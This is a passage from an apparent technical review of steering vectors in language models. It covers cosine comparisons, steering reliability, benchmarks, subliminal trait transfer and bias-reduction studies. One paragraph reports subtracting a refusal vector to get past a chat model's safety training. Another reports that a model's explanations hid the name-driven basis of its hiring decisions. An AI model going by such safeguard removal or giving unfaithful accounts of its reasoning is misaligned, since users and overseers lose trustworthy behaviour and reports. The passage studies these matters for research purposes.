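That is faster than one would expect from a stream that only accumulates. Let d be the difference in means at one layer and d + Δ the difference two layers later. If Δ is perpendicular to d, the cosine between the two differences is ‖d‖ / ‖d + Δ‖, so a cosine of 0.5 means the difference has doubled in length. If the difference grew by 4.5% per layer, as the stream of GPT-2-XL does, the cosine would still be 0.92 after two layers and 0.70 after eight. Either these differences grow much faster than that, or the layers cancel part of the old direction while they write the new one. The negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 make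 the second explanation plausible.

Nguyen and colleagues found vectors that were far apart in depth and still closely aligned. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or an unethical insider tip. For each cue, they subtracted the average activation over responses that failed to mention it from the average over responses that did. They took each vector from the layer where a probe best predicted whether the model would mention the cue. These are the cosines for Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters:

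| Cue (layer) | Professor | Metadata | Grader hint | Insider tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor (15) | 1.00 | 0.65 | −0.15 | 0.82 |
| Metadata (12) | 0.65 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| Grader hint (7) | −0.15 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.13 |
| Insider tip (41) | 0.82 | 0.49 | −0.13 | 1.00 |

The vectors from layers 15 and 41 are more alike than those from layers 12 and 15, so similarity doesn't depend only on how many layers apart the vectors are. In two smaller models, the vectors showed no consistent alignment.

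Both the cue and the layer change from one vector to the next, so the grader vector may differ from the others because of its cue or because it comes from an early layer. Two other comparisons suggest that the layer is the reason. When Nguyen and colleagues built all four vectors from templated responses at layer 24, the grader vector had cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 with the other three, although the templates may have made all four more alike. When they kept the professor cue but changed the set of questions, the vectors from layers 10, 15 and 27 had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, while the vector from layer 3 had a cosine of at most 0.17 with any of them.

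The two studies may disagree partly because they read activations at different tokens. Kocielnik and colleagues mostly used the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Their one exception to the rapid drift was a vector for a risk-seeking persona, whose versions 14 to 16 layers apart still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5. They computed that vector by averaging over the model's own responses, as Nguyen and colleagues did with theirs. Perhaps properties of a whole response keep a stable direction across layers, while the state at a single token changes as the model computes the next one. This is a guess, since the studies also differ in models and concepts. Computing both kinds of vector for the same concept in the same model would test it.

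### Averaging cosines or averaging vectors

Relations between directions can be stable even when the directions drift. Rotating every vector in a layer in the same way leaves all the cosines within that layer unchanged. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared two steering vectors at each layer and averaged the absolute cosines. The kinds of vector in a pair explained 60% of the variation in these cosines, and the layer's depth added only 4.5%.

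Averaging each vector over the layers first, and then taking one cosine, gave answers about eight times apart from these. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging vectors that are nearly perpendicular. That can't be the whole explanation, as an example with two layers and four coordinates shows:

| | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
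| Layer 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 |
| Average vectors | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 |

Each vector is perpendicular to its own version in the other layer, but the average vectors still have a cosine of 0.6. If vector 2 at layer 2 is changed to (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8), its cosine with vector 1 at that layer becomes −0.6. The average absolute cosine is still 0.6, but the average vectors now have a cosine of zero. Sign changes like this would produce a large gap between the two methods, as would negative cosines between vector 1 at one layer and vector 2 at another.

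The sign of the cosine similarity matters for steering. In the changed example, adding vector 1 raises the component along vector 2 at layer 1 and lowers it at layer 2. An average of absolute values hides this difference. Comparing vectors within each layer still makes sense, but the comparison should keep the signs.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

A difference in means is a single direction, but some concepts span more than one. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, they had to remove 17 dimensions, because the averages of 18 groups can differ in up to 17 independent directions.

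With a cycle, the difference in means can vanish altogether. Suppose a model represents the seasons as four points on a circle: winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). Someone who wants a vector for "one season later" could pair each season with the next one and subtract the averages. But every season appears once on each side, so both averages are (0, 0) and the difference is zero. The vector from winter to spring, (−1, 1), doesn't work for the others either, since it moves summer to (−2, 1). The edit that does work is a quarter turn,

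(x, y) → (−y, x)

which moves each season by a different vector. Removal also needs both dimensions. Projecting out (1, 0) puts winter and summer at the same point but leaves spring and autumn as far apart as before.

In real models, a concept may depend on several directions that don't form such a neat shape. Kocielnik and colleagues saw signs of this in the questionnaires. When they removed the directions of one other kind of vector at a time, vectors from descriptions of a risk-taker kept 72% of their effect on average. When they removed the directions of all the other kinds together, 7% was left (95% interval −11% to 25%). Similarly, when Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender directions from word embeddings one after another, others remained that a classifier could use.

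However, an extra direction may not belong to the concept. The vectors from task instructions seemed to make the models take more risks, but they kept only 32% of this effect after the researchers removed the twelve directions for wording, quantities and format. Much of the apparent risk-taking came from being told to pick a large number. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same removal, but only 7% when the researchers used them on the other game. "Risk-taking" may therefore be several narrower concepts with one name rather than one concept with several dimensions.

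## When do steering vectors work, and can cosines predict it?

If a concept like risk-taking combines several narrower concepts, its contrast pairs should produce differences that point in several directions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether this variation in direction explains why steering fails for some behaviours. They applied CAA, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, to the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Their 36 datasets contain questions about an assistant's character, goals and opinions, each with two possible answers. For example, one question in the dataset on impatience offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

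For each dataset they computed a steering vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. Their measure of success was the change in

m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax. Raising m by 1 multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by e, or about 2.7.

### A third of the questions move the wrong way

Steering raised m on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that responded best, m rose by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the kind of prompt used to make the vector. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. Steering still lowered m for 10% to 23% of the questions in these datasets, and for about half in the six that responded worst.

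These shares count every question on which m fell, even slightly. If m drops from 3 to 2.9, the probability of the wanted answer falls only from 95.3% to 94.8%. A share of one third therefore does not mean that steering ruined a third of the answers. But when m falls on half the questions in a dataset, we can't predict better than chance whether steering will raise or lower it on a given question.

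Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the analysis using the same model and datasets, so it is not an independent replication. Braun cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer in Llama 2 and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Steering difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions about it, than on the model.

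### What the cosine with the mean measures

Let dᵢ be the difference between the two activations of pair i, and let s be the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. Braun and colleagues took the cosine between each dᵢ and s. Datasets with higher cosines had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. (That pairs disagree was no surprise. Bolukbasi and colleagues already knew in 2016 that the differences between gendered words are not parallel.)

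The cosines also determine how long the steering vector is. The average of dᵢ · s is s · s, or ‖s‖². Dividing by the lengths gives

average of cos(dᵢ, s), weighted by ‖dᵢ‖ = ‖s‖ / (average of ‖dᵢ‖)

When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, and s is short. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as s in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. The formula then gives weighted cosines of about 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst.

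This builds part of the correlation into the experiment. Adding s once gives a weaker push in a dataset where s is short, so we should expect a smaller effect there even if the direction is good. The share of questions that move the wrong way is better evidence, because a small push in a good direction should still move them the right way.

The cosine with the mean also has a higher baseline, because each difference is part of the mean and so resembles it somewhat even if the pairs have nothing in common. For n perpendicular differences of equal length, the cosine is 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs and 0.32 for ten. The chance level for two independent random vectors, given in the previous section, is far too low to use here. With only a few pairs, it is better to compare each difference with the mean of the *other* differences.

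A behaviour can have a consistent direction even when the cosines are low. In CAA, the effect of the answer letter cancels in a balanced average but remains in each difference. If the shared direction contributes a length of 1 to each difference and the letter contributes a perpendicular length of 2, every difference has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the average, even though the behaviour's direction never changes.

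A high cosine does not guarantee good steering either. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of prompt, some of which put an instruction or five worked examples before the question. These additions made the differences point in more similar directions. When the prompts had instructions and no answer letter at the end, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to give a vector whose cosine with the full-data vector was above 0.95. But no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the others, probably because an instruction common to all the prompts on one side contributes to every difference, whether or not it helps change the behaviour. The cosine therefore helps predict which behaviours will respond to a given kind of prompt, but it is a poor guide to choosing the prompt.

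### What separation along the line adds

The other predictor ignores the pairs. One projects all the activations onto the line through the two group averages and measures how far apart the groups are, relative to their spread:

d′ = (gap between the averages) / √((variance with the behaviour + variance without it) / 2)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

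In principle d′ and the cosine can disagree completely, as two miniature datasets show:

| Without the behaviour → with it | Cosine of each difference with the mean | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (1, 0) and (5, 0) → (6, 0) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 3) and (0, 0) → (1, −3) | 0.32 | no overlap at all |

In the first dataset, adding the mean difference turns each activation exactly into its partner, but the groups overlap because the questions differ so much. In the second, the difference between partners varies from pair to pair in every coordinate except the first, which separates the groups perfectly.

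In the real datasets, the two measures were correlated, and higher values of both predicted larger effects and fewer questions on which steering went the wrong way. Braun suggests that d′ also explains the failures. Where the groups overlap, an activation's position along the line is a poor predictor of the behaviour, so moving it along the line is unlikely to change how later layers process it.

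Braun then looked for better directions with logistic regression and with Fisher's method, which takes the groups' covariance into account. The groups did not overlap along Fisher's direction, even in a dataset that steered badly. This is weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour there, because Braun fitted the direction to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and measured the separation on the same activations. With fewer points than coordinates, some direction will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a fair test would measure the separation on new activations.

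Braun concludes that steering is unreliable because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data cannot fix this. Seven kinds of prompt in a single model are not enough evidence for that conclusion. Braun does acknowledge that the results are correlational, and that agreement, separation and successful steering could all result from the model having a coherent direction for the behaviour.

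### Is the mean difference the best vector to add?

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is the best in one sense. They look for the vector v that brings the activations without the behaviour as close as possible to their partners, measured by average squared distance. The proof takes one line:

average of ‖dᵢ − v‖² = average of ‖dᵢ − s‖² + ‖s − v‖²

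Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = s.

The best constant vector can still be a bad fit. If all the differences have length 1 and their average cosine with s is c, then a fraction 1 − c² of the squared distance remains after steering. That is 75% for a cosine of 0.5 and 94% for a cosine of 0.25. The theorem is also about distances between activations, not what the model writes after steering.

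Im and Li compared four ways of computing the vector on seven behaviours, again with Llama 2 at layer 13. For four of the seven behaviours, the table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Mean difference | Principal component of the differences | Principal component of the activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87.5 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 79.2 |
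| Corrigibility | 85.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 79.5 |
| Self-awareness | 64.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 40.3 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 43.1 |

The mean difference had the highest probability for all seven behaviours, but the comparison is unfair to the principal components. Im and Li gave them a length of 1 and tried multipliers up to 3, whereas the mean difference kept its natural length. The two kinds of principal component are computed from different things, yet they scored within half a point of each other on every behaviour. This would be expected if neither was added strongly enough to have much effect.

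Im and Li also compute the principal component of the differences differently from the 2016 method. They first subtract the mean of the differences, which removes what the pairs have in common. The poor scores in the table are therefore not evidence against the 2016 method.

### Good at detecting, weaker at steering

Testing only Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions is narrow. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included the concept, and 72 ordinary responses from Gemma formed the other group.

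The detection test scored new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. The AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the steering test, the models answered ten everyday instructions per concept. Five of them served to choose the steering strength, and the other five to measure the result. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points gets 1.5.

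| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means detected concepts as well as any other method but steered much worse than a written prompt. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference in means stayed at 0.24.

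The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words, without access to activations, reached 0.914. The steering score may understate how well the difference in means works, because the two groups were far from ideal contrast pairs. Different models wrote them in response to different instructions, so the vector also includes the difference between GPT-4o mini's style and Gemma's. Prompting avoids this problem because it doesn't subtract one group from the other.

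Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written labels for the autoencoder's features, and they suspect that poor labels partly explain its low scores. Choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve the steering score. The linear probe also detected concepts well but steered poorly, as it had in the truth experiments of 2023.

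Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found more mixed results on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Steering with the difference in means made the model answer in JSON, a data format, 97.6% of the time without an instruction to do so. The rate was 43.9% with the best of three autoencoder features and 67.1% with the word "JSON" added to the prompt. For answers in lowercase, the rates were 95.6% with the difference in means, 92.2% with the better of two features, and 80.0% with a written instruction.

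Here steering beat prompting, the reverse of the ranking on AxBench. The most likely reason is the difference in scoring. The format test checks only the format, so a vector that overwhelms everything else can still do well on it. AxBench also takes points off for answers that ignore the question or read badly.

On arithmetic word problems, Xie reports that an autoencoder feature outperformed the difference in means. A constant push along the feature made the model repeat single words, so Xie reduced the strength with every token:

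strength at token t = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

The parameters ω and k set how fast the steering fades, and it was nearly gone after about nine tokens. By then the model had started to reason step by step and could continue without it. Xie compares the effect to adding one more guiding word to the prompt.

### What does a successful edit prove?

Researchers often take successful steering as evidence that they have found where a model represents a concept. For example, a reader might conclude from Li and colleagues' work on truthfulness that the attention heads they shifted are where the model represents truth.

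Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. If the chosen heads are special, the best possible edit there should work better than the best possible edit elsewhere. To find the best edit at a given location, they adapted the training methods that developers use to align whole models. The best edits at randomly chosen heads worked as well as training the full model, so the original location was not special, even though the evidence from editing had looked strong.

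A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's score for "true" is u + w. One head supplies u, which is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another supplies w, which is always 0. Adding 2 to either number raises the score by 2, so both edits work equally well, but only u contains information about truth. In a transformer, all the heads write into the same residual stream, so a suitable vector can reach the later layers from many places.

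The difference in means is less exposed to this problem than an optimised edit. In the toy model it is 2 for u and 0 for w, so it can't steer the model through the second head. A successful edit of this kind shows that the chosen activations differ with the concept and that later layers respond to the difference. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on that location, or that no other direction would work. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from different kinds of prompt and found cosines between them as low as 0.07, yet the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

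### Following a trait from teacher to student

Researchers also use cosines to observe what a model learns during training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied an effect that Cloud and colleagues had discovered. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then writes sequences of numbers. Researchers remove anything that could refer to cats, then use the numbers to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction. The student starts to prefer cats too. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the share of answers naming the cat as favourite animal rose from 2.0% to an average of 67.7%.

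Blank and colleagues computed two differences in means on the same prompts. The teacher vector is the average activation with the cat instruction minus the average with a neutral one. The student's shift after n training steps is its average activation minus that of the original model, both with the neutral instruction. Their measure is

EASₙ = cos(teacher vector, student's shift after n steps)

averaged over the layers. It rose steadily during training. For control students, trained on numbers from a teacher without the special instruction, it stayed near 0.1.

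That control value is well above the chance level for random vectors, so even ordinary training on numbers moves the activations slightly towards the teacher vector. To remove what the traits share, Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over all traits from each vector, much as in mean-centring of activations. Cosines between teachers and students with the same trait were still high, while those for different traits were typically near zero. The cosine can therefore show when in training a student moves towards one particular trait.

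Cosine similarity cannot show how far the student has moved, because it ignores length. A student whose shift is a hundredth as long as the teacher vector still has a cosine of 1 if the two point in the same direction. A high cosine also doesn't show that the student's behaviour has changed. In another experiment, the researchers steered teachers with random vectors instead of giving them instructions. The students' cosines with these vectors rose above 0.5 within 1,000 steps, as they did with meaningful vectors, although a random vector represents no trait.

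Testing whether the direction causes the preference requires an intervention. Blank and colleagues reset the trained student's component along its own shift to its value in the original model, which removed more than half of the trait. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The second test is more convincing because the researchers edited only the teacher and measured the effect on an unedited student. Both results come from students trained through small added matrices (LoRA). When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the student did not acquire the preference.

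A simple steering test did predict which preferences would transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to the original model and recorded how often it named the animal. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the preference that students later acquired. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and no student learned to prefer them. Steering worked well for peacocks, but students acquired that preference only after ten passes through the numbers instead of the usual two.

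## Can steering reduce social bias in language models?

An early experiment on steering and social bias tried to make a model *more* biased, to test how easily steering could overcome its safety training. It applied CAA, the method of averaged contrast pairs, to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Each pair repeated a question about gender, race or religion, once with a stereotyped answer and once with an anti-stereotyped one. When the experimenter added twice the resulting vector at layer 10, the model described the prompts as offensive and refused to answer. It gave openly biased answers only when the experimenter also subtracted a vector for refusal. Subtracting the refusal vector alone produced bland answers.

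The race vector also made answers about gender and religion more stereotyped. The race and gender vectors had a very high cosine in the chat model, much higher than in the base model (the same model before its training as an assistant). One possible reason is that the stereotyped answer in every pair also goes along with something objectionable, so all the vectors share that difference. This would also explain why each vector had a negative cosine with the refusal vector. The evidence is a set of example outputs without a bias score, and the experiment didn't test whether subtracting the vectors makes answers fairer.

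### Steering on bias benchmarks

Siddique and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, using the BBQ question set. A typical question mentions a meeting between a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old and asks who forgot about it. The text gives the answer in half of the questions. In the rest it doesn't, so the right answer is that one can't tell.

They computed one vector for each of eight categories, such as age and race, from 300 pairs per category. Their paper illustrates the idea with "accepting" and "prejudiced" prompts, but the pairs in the experiments were BBQ questions followed by the letter of a more or a less stereotyped answer. They chose the layer and strength on separate questions, then compared steering with three alternatives: a sentence asking for fair answers, a method in which the model checks its own answers for bias (Self-Debias), and fine-tuning on the same BBQ data. These are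 the averages over the categories:

| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Fairness prompt | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Higher scores are better in every column. CLEAR-Bias uses prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, StereoSet compares the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and MMLU is a general exam with four options per question. Steering lowered the MMLU score by 3.9 points, while the fine-tuned model scored little better than guessing.

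The BBQ gain is harder to interpret. When the text doesn't give the answer, the less stereotyped choice is often "can't tell", so the vector may partly push the model towards that reply. This would raise accuracy on that half of BBQ and lower it on the half where the text does give the answer, and a single accuracy figure for both halves can't show this.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, ran into what looks like this problem. Their vector is a difference in means from 110 BBQ pairs, again with different answer letters after the same question. (As printed, their definitions give the vector the opposite sign, but the rest of the paper makes clear that it points from biased to unbiased.) They add it only when a linear classifier, reading the activation a at the last token, predicts a stereotyped answer:

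a′ = a + v if σ(w · a + b) < 0.5, and a′ = a otherwise

The classifier acts as a gate. They also tested the vector without it, which gave these accuracies on BBQ:

| Model | No steering | Vector always on | Vector with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |

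The table omits two Vicuna models because the paper prints the same three ungated results for both, which looks like a copying mistake. In Llama 3, the vector alone cut the bias score on questions without a clear answer from 13.6 to 0.7, but it also lowered accuracy by almost nine points. With the gate, the bias score was 1.5 and accuracy rose. This pattern is consistent with the ungated vector making the model answer "can't tell" too often, although the overall accuracies don't prove it.

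The gate's results on BBQ are probably inflated, because Li and colleagues trained it on four fifths of a data set that contained all 58,492 BBQ questions and then tested it on those same questions. The data set also included over 10,000 MMLU examples, so the loss of at most 0.4 points on MMLU isn't independent evidence either. Losses were at most 0.2 points on ARC and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions that weren't in the gate's training data. Losses this small probably mean that the gate rarely opens on science questions, since the ungated vector could considerably worsen results on BBQ.

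On UNQOVER, a different set of questions about stereotypes, the gated vector raised Llama 3's accuracy from 20.8% to 58.0%. A competing prompt-based method reached 99.8% on UNQOVER but lowered Llama 3's accuracy on BBQ.

In both papers, steering had much smaller effects on tests that compare the probabilities of whole sentences. In Siddique and colleagues' experiments, it added 12.8 points on BBQ but only 1.0 on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs, a test similar to StereoSet, FairSteer lowered the preference for stereotyped sentences by 0.4 to 1.5 points, from starting values between 68 and 71. The gate may not open on such sentences. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in word embeddings, where debiasing removed the bias measured by the test closest to the method but left most of the bias measured by other tests.

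### A vector weighted by the model's own predictions

Cyberey and colleagues looked for a vector for gender itself, not for stereotyped answers. They asked eight models to name the gender described in a sentence, and gave each prompt x the score

sₓ = P(female words) − P(male words)

where P is the model's probability for its next token. Prompts with a score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 the male group, and those in between the neutral group. If h̄ₒ is the average activation of the neutral group, the female side of the vector is

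v_F = Σ sₓ (hₓ − h̄ₒ) / Σ sₓ

where the sums run over the female group. The male side v_M has the same formula, and the steering vector is v_F − v_M after each side has been rescaled to length 1. Compared with a plain difference in means, prompts with a clearer gender count for more. The rescaling also gives both sides equal weight, whereas in a plain difference the side further from neutral dominates.

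On new prompts, the activations' projections on this vector had an average correlation of 0.92 with the scores, compared with 0.86 for difference in means. The largest improvement was in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, from 0.69 to 0.88, while two of the eight models showed no difference. Removing the activations' component along this vector at one layer reduced the typical size of the scores from 0.57 to 0.18 on average, compared with a reduction to 0.28 using the difference-in-means vector.

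The comparison somewhat favours the new vector, since the vector is built using the scores as weights and then tested on how well it predicts such scores. The score is also a flawed measure of bias. About half of the sentences kept their explicitly gendered words, and a model that names the gender in those is correct. A score near zero means that the model has lost this ability. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep gender in words like *queen*, but this edit removes it everywhere.

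Tests on other tasks measure bias more directly. In one, a small Qwen model filled in a pronoun in sentences about people at work. Projections on the gender vector still had a correlation of 0.82 with its choices, but most sentences lay on the female side of zero, including many for which the model preferred *he*. Zero was again not the neutral point, so simply removing the gender component left much of the male bias in place. The correction worked better after Cyberey and colleagues subtracted the average activation for this task.

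In the other task, the prompts asked what someone with a given first name does for work. Before the edit, the model gave men and women different jobs. The difference was clearest for *software engineer* in technology and *nurse* in healthcare. The edit narrowed the gap for most of the common job titles. Cyberey and colleagues report no test of the model's general ability, so we don't know whether the edit reduces it.

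### Prompts and internal edits in hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave small models profiles of invented applicants whose names suggested their race. For each profile, they calculated the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions across four races, then averaged the results over all profiles. On this scale, 0 means no difference between races and 50 is the maximum.

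Google's Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, favoured White and Asian names, with bias scores of 13.5 for university admissions and 8.6 for hiring. An instruction not to discriminate raised these scores to 19.6 and 20.3. When a stronger instruction said that race must not influence the decision, Gemma rejected every job applicant, so its hiring score fell to zero.

Nguyen and Tan didn't use a difference in means. They trained a 500-dimensional subspace such that swapping its contents between two applicants changes the decision as swapping their names would. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the swap replaces an applicant's activation h with

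h′ = (h − P h) + P h_other

Replacing P h with its average over all applicants lowered the bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Removing P h reduced bias further in admissions, but it made Gemma reject every applicant in hiring. Removing a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject every applicant in both tasks.

The subspace from admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.

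Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested larger models on real résumés from the IT sector. They changed only the candidate's name and pronouns, and always included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept gaps in interview rates below two percentage points. The gaps widened when they added details from a real company's careers page or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

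Adding a description of Meta's culture widened Mistral Small's gap between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 points and produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, unlike the bias that Nguyen and Tan found in Gemma. Deleting the passages about diversity from the description made little difference.

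Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't expose the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 résumés changed when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks computed the difference in means d from a separate set of artificial prompts, averaging over all token positions. They divided each coordinate of d by that coordinate's standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1 to get a direction u. The edit sets each activation's component along u to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. They applied it for race and gender at every layer and token position in four open models. Outsiders can't do this to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because it requires access to the activations. With only instructions against bias in the prompt, gaps reached 11 points. Adding the edit brought them below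 2.5 in every setting, and usually below 1.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Candidates accepted before | Candidates accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for the smaller Gemma 3, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap moves the average by at most 6 points if the new common rate lies between the old ones. Closing two such gaps, for race and for gender, would therefore move it by at most 12 points, so the edit must also have made this model less strict.

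The midpoint also mattered. In early trials, setting the component to zero worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

It is unclear why this edit carried over from artificial prompts to real résumés but Nguyen and Tan's failed on a bulleted list. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited one direction per attribute at every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan edited a large subspace at one layer and only at the last token. Testing these differences one at a time could show which of them matter.

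### When recognising race reduces bias

Removing race assumes that a model treats people more fairly when it can't detect their race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe a case where the opposite seems to hold. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the aligned version, which was trained further to be helpful and safe. In some prompts, they asked directly whether the model agreed that *black* is related to, for example, *revolver*. In others, they asked it to pair *black* and *white* with words such as *wallet* and *revolver*.

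| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions: biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Word pairing: *black* with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score 0% in the first row and 50% in the second. When names such as *DeShawn* and *Jake* replaced the two colour words, the aligned model's pairing score fell to 38.5%.

To find out how the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 interpreted *black* and *white*, Sun and colleagues copied the words' activations into a different prompt for identifying whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, the copied activations favoured "color" as strongly as those from prompts explicitly about colours, while activations from names favoured "race". In the base model, the activations for *black* and *white* showed only a slight preference. So alignment hadn't erased the concept of race, but the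 model no longer applied it to an ambiguous word.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations of *black* and *white* with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the replacement worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model to treat the two words as racial terms reduced the share to 42.4%. Their explanation is that the model's safety training takes effect only when the model detects that race is involved.

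It is debatable whether the pairings show racial bias. If the model treats *black* as a colour, pairing it with *unpleasant* may reflect expressions like "a black day". Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, whatever its source.

They added race to the activations but never tried removing it, so the effects of removal can only be inferred here. Suppose the other associations of *black* add 3 to the score for pairing it with *revolver*, and recognising race subtracts 4. The total is −1, so the model avoids the pairing. Removing race would raise the score to 3, which favours the pairing. In the hiring study, the two résumés were identical except for the name. If the name *Tamika* adds 1 to a candidate's score because the model infers race and gender from it, removing those attributes would eliminate the whole difference. Removing a race direction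 should therefore help where the decision depends on race itself, but could do harm where recognising race counteracts another association.

### Can a classifier still recover the attribute?

Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 test would apply here with few changes. Researchers would edit the activations, train a new classifier to predict race or gender from them, and test it on names left out of its training data. The test should include later layers, since they can rebuild what an edit removes. None of the papers discussed above reports such a classifier, but they all date from 2025, and later papers may report one.

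The closest test is Cyberey and colleagues' own measure, in which the model often fails to name a gender after the edit. But this measure relies on the same output they used to define the vector, much as the 2016 analogies relied on the direction that hard debiasing had removed. A newly trained classifier might still detect gender when the model's output no longer shows it.

For the hiring edit, the formulas suggest that a linear classifier would often succeed. After the edit, the difference between the two group averages at that layer is

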